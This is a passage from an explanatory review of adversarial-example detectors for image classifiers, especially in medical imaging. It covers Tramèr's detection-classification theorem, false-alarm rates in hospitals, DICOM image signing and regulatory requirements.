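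Medical Aegis's designers call it the first defence to deal successfully with strong adaptive attacks on medical images, but that claim is based on their own attacks. No independent group seems to have re-tested it, and it was not among the five defences that Levy and colleagues attacked.

### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, also train a detector on attacks aimed at itself, and report how many of those attacks get through. Their detector, which they call a verifier, is a second classifier. It starts as a copy of the first, which stays fixed. At each training step, an attacker looks for an altered image u within the budget that minimises:

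ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 G(u, r)

Here f is the original classifier, g the verifier, y the correct label and r a wrong label the attacker wants. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from y. G measures how far the image's internal activations are from a "signature" of up to 256 values that distinguish genuine members of class r from attacks. The verifier then learns to label u correctly while keeping its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

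Once deployed, the detector no longer needs the signatures. Its score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. If the classifier outputs "cat" and the verifier assigns "cat" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 95% of clean images pass.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on three sets of natural images. Images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) are 32 pixels across, and those in STL-10 are 96. They also attacked four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at that detector's score. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that went undetected. An attack counted as successful if it made the classifier output the wrong label the attacker wanted.

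| Images | Verifier, PGD | Verifier, CW | Best of the four simpler detectors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 37.6 | 99.7 |

The false-positive rate was 5.1% to 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, the verifier stopped about 43% of informed PGD attacks, while a diagonal version of the Mahalanobis detector stopped none. Two stronger variants of PGD that the verifier had not trained on did no better, getting through 57.1% and 57.5% of the time, but they had the same limit on how much they could change each pixel.

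CW could change the image by up to 3.0, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, which by the same measure comes to at most 1.7 on a 32×32 colour image and 5.2 on a 96×96 one. CW was therefore allowed larger changes than PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where almost every attack passed, and smaller ones on STL-10, where most failed. The verifier's weakness may have as much to do with the size of the change as with how the attacker measures it.

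Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from training it on attacks against itself. Without this training, the share of PGD attacks that passed on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection worse. With them, 57.2% of the attacks passed, compared with 51.1% without them.

The verifier has to label attacked images correctly, so it is an adversarially trained classifier, and it is less accurate on clean images, as such classifiers usually are. It labeled 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far achieved robust detection through robust classification, and a theorem explains why it may be hard to achieve any other way.

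### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a detector that works against every perturbation up to a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that works up to ε/2. The difference in difficulty between detection and classification is therefore smaller than it looks, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

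Take a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x itself and labels it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Now suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2, giving x̂. The new classifier receives only x̂ and works as follows:

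1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ until the system accepts one. Call that image x′ and return its label.

The search always has something to find, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. It may find a different image first, but that doesn't matter. The distance from x to x′ can't exceed the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

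d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is an accepted image within ε of x, and by the second condition the system labels it correctly. If the system accepts x̂ in the first step, the same condition applies, since x̂ is also within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore right whenever the original system is robust on x, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's at ε.

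For example, suppose a detector is robust to changes of up to eight grey levels per pixel, and an attacker changes a pneumonia X-ray by four. The detector rejects the altered X-ray. The classifier then searches within four levels of it and finds an accepted image that differs from the original by seven. Because seven is within the detector's limit of eight, the accepted image's label must be "pneumonia".

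Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a developer can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Suppose an attacked image x̂ within ε of a clean image x passed with the wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label, including the one halfway between x̂ and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier labels it correctly, which is a contradiction. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its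 accuracy on clean images may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

A rejection option therefore roughly doubles the perturbation that a defence can handle, which can be useful. Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 79% for changes of up to 4/255, among classifiers trained without images from outside the dataset. By the reverse construction, a detector could reach the same accuracy at 8/255, where classifiers of the same family reach about 64%.

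### Checking published claims

The theorem shows that a claim of 90% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at 8/255 implies the same accuracy for a classifier at 4/255. The best classifier at 4/255 reached 79% in 2022, so researchers would have been suspicious of a classifier claim of 90%, but they might not have questioned the detector claim.

To make the comparison, Tramèr converts a detector's published error rates into a robust accuracy:

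robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + error rate on clean images)

A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a false-positive rate of 20%, a false-negative rate (the share of attacks it misses) of 19% and a clean error rate of 5% on CIFAR-10. Subtracting these three errors from 100% shows that a classifier built from the detector would, in theory, have a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the detector's attack budget. This is a lower bound because one image can count towards more than one of the errors. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at that budget. Raghuram and colleagues had tested the detector with adaptive attacks, which were presumably too weak.

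Tramèr did this for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows five detectors whose methods also appear in medical work or in the tests of adaptive attacks.

| Detector | Images and budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget (%) | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, 4.2 in total | 99 | 72 |
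| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | 81 | 59 |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, 2.7 in total | 43 | 36 |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, 1.0 in total | 67 | 54 |
| Response to added noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 66 | 79 |

The last detector passed the check, even though Tramèr and colleagues had defeated it two years earlier. The check gives reason to suspect a detector that implies an implausible classifier, but passing it doesn't show that a detector works.

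Robust classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to support most of these claims. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71% for changes of up to 8/255, up from 44.04% for the best-known model of 2018. The leading model, from 2024, was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Another model scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, but an attack tailored to it reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

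The leaderboard is somewhat out of date. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% on the same test with a vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Bunzel gives 62.12% for the top model.

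These classifiers are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Detectors don't escape such costs. Where theory proves that a classifier must trade accuracy on clean images for robustness at ε, the same trade-off applies to a detector at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, but the proof gives 2ε.)

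Medical Aegis's results are suspicious for the same reason as those of the 12 detectors. On retinal images with VGG16, it had an AUC of 100% against the informed attacker at 16/256, and the classifier was right on 99.6% of compressed clean images. If that AUC held against every attack, some threshold would separate attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly. The theorem would then imply a retinal classifier that is right about 99% of the time under any change of up to 8/256. There is no leaderboard for medical images, and a two-class test is easier than one with ten classes. But Ma and colleagues made ordinary medical classifiers almost always wrong with changes of one grey level or less. A classifier that withstood changes of eight levels would be a major discovery, which the paper doesn't claim. It is more likely that the attack fell short of the worst case.

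The result claimed for the verifier is much more modest. Its error rates on CIFAR-10 under PGD were 5.55%, 57.23% and 7.02%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255, or about 38% if the errors were independent. Both figures are well below the 79% that classifiers reach at half that distance, so the result is believable.

It is also less useful than it first appears. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the same type of network as the verifier, with 52.48% robust accuracy at the full 8/255 and 85.71% accuracy on clean images. A similar network trained on extra synthetic images gets 58.50% and 87.35%. Both classifiers mislabel a smaller share of attacked images than the verifier's system accepts with a wrong label. The verifier's system accepts and correctly labels at least 87% of clean images, which gives it little or no advantage over the better classifier.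 The comparison is rough, because the attacks differed and the verifier trained on only half of the usual training images, but it suggests that a developer who is able to train a robust verifier should also consider using a robust classifier alone.

### What the theorem leaves open

The main limit is the search for an image the detector accepts. A 224-by-224-pixel X-ray has 50,176 pixels, and if each can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are 3 to the power of 50,176 images to check. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but this isn't guaranteed. An excellent detector could therefore exist that no one can turn into a practical classifier.

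Tramèr accepts this but thinks such a detector would still be surprising. The construction uses the detector unchanged, with no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. Adversarially trained networks can already label every attacked training image in CIFAR-10 correctly, but they fail on new images. No one knows how to improve on that by using more computation when classifying an image. This argument rests on current experience and could turn out to be wrong.

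Certified defences, whose designers prove that no attack within the budget can succeed, provide some evidence that the factor of two holds in practice. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

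The search is much easier for DNA. The first theorem works for any proper distance, including the number of letters that differ between two sequences. A detector robust to any two changed letters in a 300-letter sequence would give a classifier robust to any one changed letter, and the search would cover only 900 variants. Checking them all would take nine seconds at a hundredth of a second each.

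But such a detector can't exist for every sequence. A healthy haemoglobin gene and a sickle-cell one can differ by a single letter, and both are genuine inputs. A detector robust on the healthy sequence would have to reject the sickle-cell sequence or call it healthy, so it couldn't also be robust on the sickle-cell sequence, which requires accepting that sequence and calling it diseased. More computing power can't resolve this conflict, which arises whenever the budget is large enough to turn one genuine input into another with a different label.

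The proof also needs a distance that obeys the inequality used above, so it does not cover some realistic attacks. For instance, researchers usually describe an adversarial patch by the area it covers. Two small patches, one in each lung, can add up to a change outside the budget because no single small patch covers both areas. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

Finally, the theorem applies only to detectors that withstand every perturbation within the budget. It doesn't cover a detector that stops a fraudster who uses off-the-shelf software, or one that forces an informed attacker to make larger changes or more attempts. Developers can claim either of these without implying a breakthrough in classification, if they specify the type of attacker.

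## False alarms, rare attacks and proof of origin in hospitals

Tramèr's theorem does not apply to a detector that only has to stop off-the-shelf attacks, but a hospital still has to deal with the detector's alarms. The share of those alarms that are real depends on both the detector and how common attacks are.

Suppose a group of hospitals runs 100,000 scans a year through a classifier, and 10 of them are adversarial. The 10 is an assumption and may be high, since there is no confirmed attack on a deployed clinical model. Suppose also that the hospitals use a detector as good as Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise-based one, which averaged a 94.8% true-positive rate and a 3.0% false-positive rate against standard attacks. It would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks and raise about 3,000 false alarms on the other 99,990 scans, so only about one alarm in 317 would be real.

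In general, if a share π of scans is adversarial, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table repeats the sum with lower false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 0.9% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8.7% |
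| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 49% |

The 0.9% false-alarm rate is the lowest in any of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's 36 tests, and the other two rates are hypothetical. The table also favors the detector by keeping the true-positive rate at 94.8%, since a stricter threshold would normally miss more attacks. A study of the usual size couldn't confirm a rate as low as 0.01%. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean scans without a single false alarm, and the two researchers' chest X-ray test set had 624 images.

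If attacks were much more common, a larger share of the alarms would be real. With 1,000 adversarial scans in 100,000, that share would be about 24%, even at a 3.0% false-positive rate.

### Why ordinary scans set off detectors

The 3.0% is probably a best case, because the clean test images came from the same collections as the classifier's training images. Kulkarni and colleagues list reasons why images from another hospital may differ, including the make of the equipment, its settings, the patients and the way a disease appears in them. Each can trigger an outlier test:

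- A new scanner has its own noise and sharpening, which changes the fine texture of every image. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study in which models could still tell where scans came from after careful preprocessing to remove such differences.
- Image compression removes fine detail and can leave faint edges between blocks of pixels.
- A rare disease may have few or no examples in the training data, so its features can lie in a sparse region, much like those of an attacked image.
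- Unfamiliar patients, such as children at a hospital whose model learned from adults, have different anatomy.

A patient's movement during a scan can make the image look like an outlier. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) simulates head movements of up to 10 degrees or 10 millimetres in brain scans and counts the resulting images as ones a detector should flag. In a detector meant to find attacks, those flags would be false alarms.

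*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 outlier detectors on medical images. The best overall was a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of the network. With a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, it separated familiar brain scans from scans made with a different scanner or a different type of MRI with an AUC of 100%. A threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar scans would therefore have flagged all the others. On tissue slides, the AUC for images from other scanners was 99.2%.

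The same detector did much worse when slides came from the familiar scanner but showed a different cancer. It evidently responded more to the equipment than to the disease. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to its use of the network's early layers, where differences in edges and colour show up most clearly. A version that used only the second-to-last layer had an AUC of just 58.6% for the other slide scanners. Medical Aegis also depends on early layers, so it may be prone to the same false alarms, but nobody seems to have tested it on images from a new scanner.

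### False-positive rates at another hospital

No published study seems to report the false-positive rate of an adversarial-example detector on another hospital's scans. The closest measurement concerns a detector of AI-generated images. Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, trained a classifier to tell genuine chest X-rays from synthetic ones. To set its threshold, they ranked each new image against 3,000 genuine X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the public archive that Li and Zhu also used:

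p(x) = (1 + number of the n genuine images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags an image if p is 0.05 or less. If 100 of the 3,000 genuine X-rays look at least as suspicious as the new one, p is 101/3,001, or 0.034, so the detector flags it. The method keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below 5% if new genuine images come from the same population as the 3,000. The table shows the results when this condition was met and when it was not.

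| Genuine X-rays | Flagged as synthetic |
|---|---|
| Same archive | 110 of 2,297 (4.8%) |
| Another collection, from Indiana University | 568 of 957 (59.4%) |
| Same archive, after JPEG compression | 820 of 1,000 (82.0%) |
| Same archive, after shrinking and enlarging | 807 of 1,000 (80.7%) |

A second classifier, which used features from a medical image model, flagged only 15.9% of the Indiana X-rays. The choice of features therefore matters a lot, but 15.9% is still more than three times the intended rate.

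Resetting the threshold helps only partly. When Shahriyar and colleagues recalibrated it on compressed images, the false-positive rate fell from 82.0% to 6.5%, but the share of synthetic images caught also fell, from 98.7% to 48.6%. Compression had made real and synthetic images harder to tell apart, which changing the threshold could not fix.

These percentages show how badly a threshold can fail when the images change, though they don't apply directly to detectors of adversarial examples, which look for different traces. At a false-positive rate of 59.4%, the hospitals in the example above would get about 59,000 false alarms a year.

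### What a clinician can do with an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to disregard the classifier and have a radiologist read the scan. A small perturbation leaves the anatomy unchanged, so the radiologist should reach the same diagnosis as from the unaltered scan. If radiologists read every scan anyway, this adds little work. If the classifier normally replaces a reader and each extra reading takes five minutes, 3,000 false alarms a year would take 250 hours, or about 26 hours for each attack caught.

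Repeating the scan is rarely a good idea, since it takes time and, for X-rays and CT, exposes the patient to more radiation. Staff can instead compare the file with the copy on the scanner. An alarm also doesn't justify accusing anyone of fraud, because in this example 99.7% of the accusations would be wrong.

False alarms may also affect some patients more than others. Shahriyar and colleagues ran a separate automated check of image quality, which passed 83.1% of standard chest X-rays but only 47.5% of those taken at the bedside with portable machines. Patients who need a bedside X-ray are often the sickest. If a detector reacted to tubes and awkward positioning, it would flag their X-rays most often, and they would lose the model's help more often than other patients.

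Human review is less reliable if someone has forged the image or altered the anatomy it shows. In a study described in the Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, radiologists who knew that a set contained synthetic X-rays told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. They needed evidence of where each image came from, which the pixels alone could not provide.

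### Signing the image at the scanner

After defeating five medical defences, Levy and colleagues concluded that hospitals should put more effort into network security than into detectors. They argue that medicine has an advantage over fields such as malware detection and face recognition, where the attacker usually controls the input from the start. A hospital makes its own scans and keeps them on its own network, so it can restrict access to the files and check that nobody has changed them.

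Restricting access involves ordinary security work, such as encrypting network traffic, installing updates and limiting which accounts can alter an image. An access log helps investigators find out who made a change. To check for changes, Levy and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which work as follows:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the image file, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes.
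2. The scanner encrypts the hash with a private key that no other device has. The encrypted hash is the signature, and the scanner stores it in the file.
3. Before running the classifier, the receiving system computes the hash of the file again.
4. It decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the file has changed since the scanner signed it.

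A signature check catches a perturbation of one grey level as easily as a large one, whereas small perturbations are the hardest for most detectors to catch. Knowing how the check works doesn't help the attacker, because the check has no gradient to follow and the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered image without the private key.

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the creator's signature covers the pixels and details such as the study's identifiers and the equipment. The same document says that service or installation engineers typically set up the keys. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) describes another signature, for the technician or physician who approves an image. This signature lets later systems confirm that the pixels are the ones that person saw.

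The standard still permits MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker who got one of them signed could later swap in the other. Altering an image that a scanner has already signed is much harder, but hospitals still have good reason to choose one of the newer hash functions the standard also allows.

Signatures produce false alarms too, because legitimate software also changes files. Compressing a signed image, or removing a patient's name from the pixels, breaks the signature just as an attack does. If this happened to one file in 1,000, the hospitals in the example would have about 100 failed checks a year. But a failed check is proof that the file changed, and staff can compare it with the original to find out how. Hospitals can also avoid many of these failures by verifying each image before processing it, then signing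 the processed version.

### Tampering that signatures miss

A signature protects an image only after the scanner has signed it. If malware on the scanner alters the image first, the scanner will sign the altered version. An attacker who steals the private key can sign anything. An image can also change after verification, inside the computer that runs the classifier.

The scene in front of the camera may also be false. A dishonest dermatologist who photographs somebody else's mole, or a printed picture of one, gets a valid signature from the camera. An ECG altered by the device that Ono and colleagues built to inject signals into the sensor would also get a valid signature, because the recording is already wrong when the monitor stores it. So would an image of a tissue sample that was swapped before it reached the microscope.

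Many images will come from sources that don't sign their files, such as patients' phones, old scanners and other hospitals. If the receiving system accepts unsigned files without further checks, an attacker can remove the signature. Shahriyar and colleagues propose recording the evidence for each image's origin as verified, unsupported or unknown, so that an image with no record doesn't pass for a verified one. They tested this on only eight X-rays. Using verified records alone, the system accepted all four genuine examinations. When they added automated quality and origin checks, it accepted only two, because the checks rejected images that already had better evidence in their verified records.

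Levy and colleagues go too far when they say that the medical community can use its two advantages to guarantee the security of its models. They describe hospital image networks as closed systems but also cite reports of a billion exposed medical images. Their argument holds better for sabotage than for fraud, because a clinic committing fraud may control the camera as well as send the image.

### How common signing is

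No survey seems to report what share of scanners sign their images, but the available evidence suggests it is small. DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001, but the creator's signature is optional in NEMA's 2024 edition, even for equipment that supports it. In 2022, Levy and colleagues wrote only that some scanners could create signatures. An expert quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's undated article *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* says most of the standard's security features are unusable because manufacturers haven't implemented them. He also wants receiving systems to check signatures routinely and warn staff when one is missing. RSNA's 2026 article still lists signing at capture as a recommendation, which suggests it is not yet routine.

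Manufacturers and hospitals are partly waiting for each other to adopt image signing. A hospital gains little from a scanner that signs its images if its other systems can't verify the signatures, and manufacturers have little reason to add a feature that few customers request. Someone must also issue keys to every device and renew the certificates before they expire. A hospital with older scanners could connect each one to a small computer that signs its images, but the signature would not reveal changes made before an image reached that computer.

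### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the EU and the United States treat adversarial inputs as a security risk that manufacturers must manage, and largely let them choose the method. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

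The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists "model evasion", its term for deceiving a model with altered inputs, among the security threats to AI devices. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing addresses the risks to the model. FDA guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's draft sets a minimum detection rate.

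### Reasons to keep a detector

A detector can check images that have no signature, including photographs sent to an insurer, and it can catch a fraudster who runs standard attack software. It may also make an informed attack somewhat harder. Levy and colleagues defeated five defences, but two of them had this effect.

Catching faulty inputs may be a better reason to use a detector than catching attacks. Gutbrod and colleagues' detector almost perfectly separated one type of MRI from another. Flagging the second type is a false alarm if the hospital is looking for attacks, but it is useful because a classifier trained on one type should not be reading the other. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 scans are of the wrong type or badly exposed, and the detector flags 90% of them. Together with the 9 attacks, that makes about 460 useful alarms, or 13% of all alarms instead of 0.3%. The 500 and the 90%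 are assumptions, but mistakes of this kind are surely more common than attacks.

A hospital can also detect some problems by counting its daily alarms. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the example produces about eight false alarms a day. If they occur independently, the daily number will rarely exceed 17. An attacker who altered 30 scans in one day would add about 28 alarms, which would be a clear rise, but ten attacks spread over a year would not noticeably change the daily count. A new scanner could cause a similar jump, which the hospital would also want to know about. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend regularly checking a deployed model against scans labelled by people, and a sudden rise in alarms would be a good reason to run that check early.

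To get these benefits, a hospital would have to set the threshold using its own recent scans and retest it whenever equipment or image processing changes. For most alarms, an accurate alert would be "Unusual image: read without the model" rather than "possible attack", which would nearly always be wrong.
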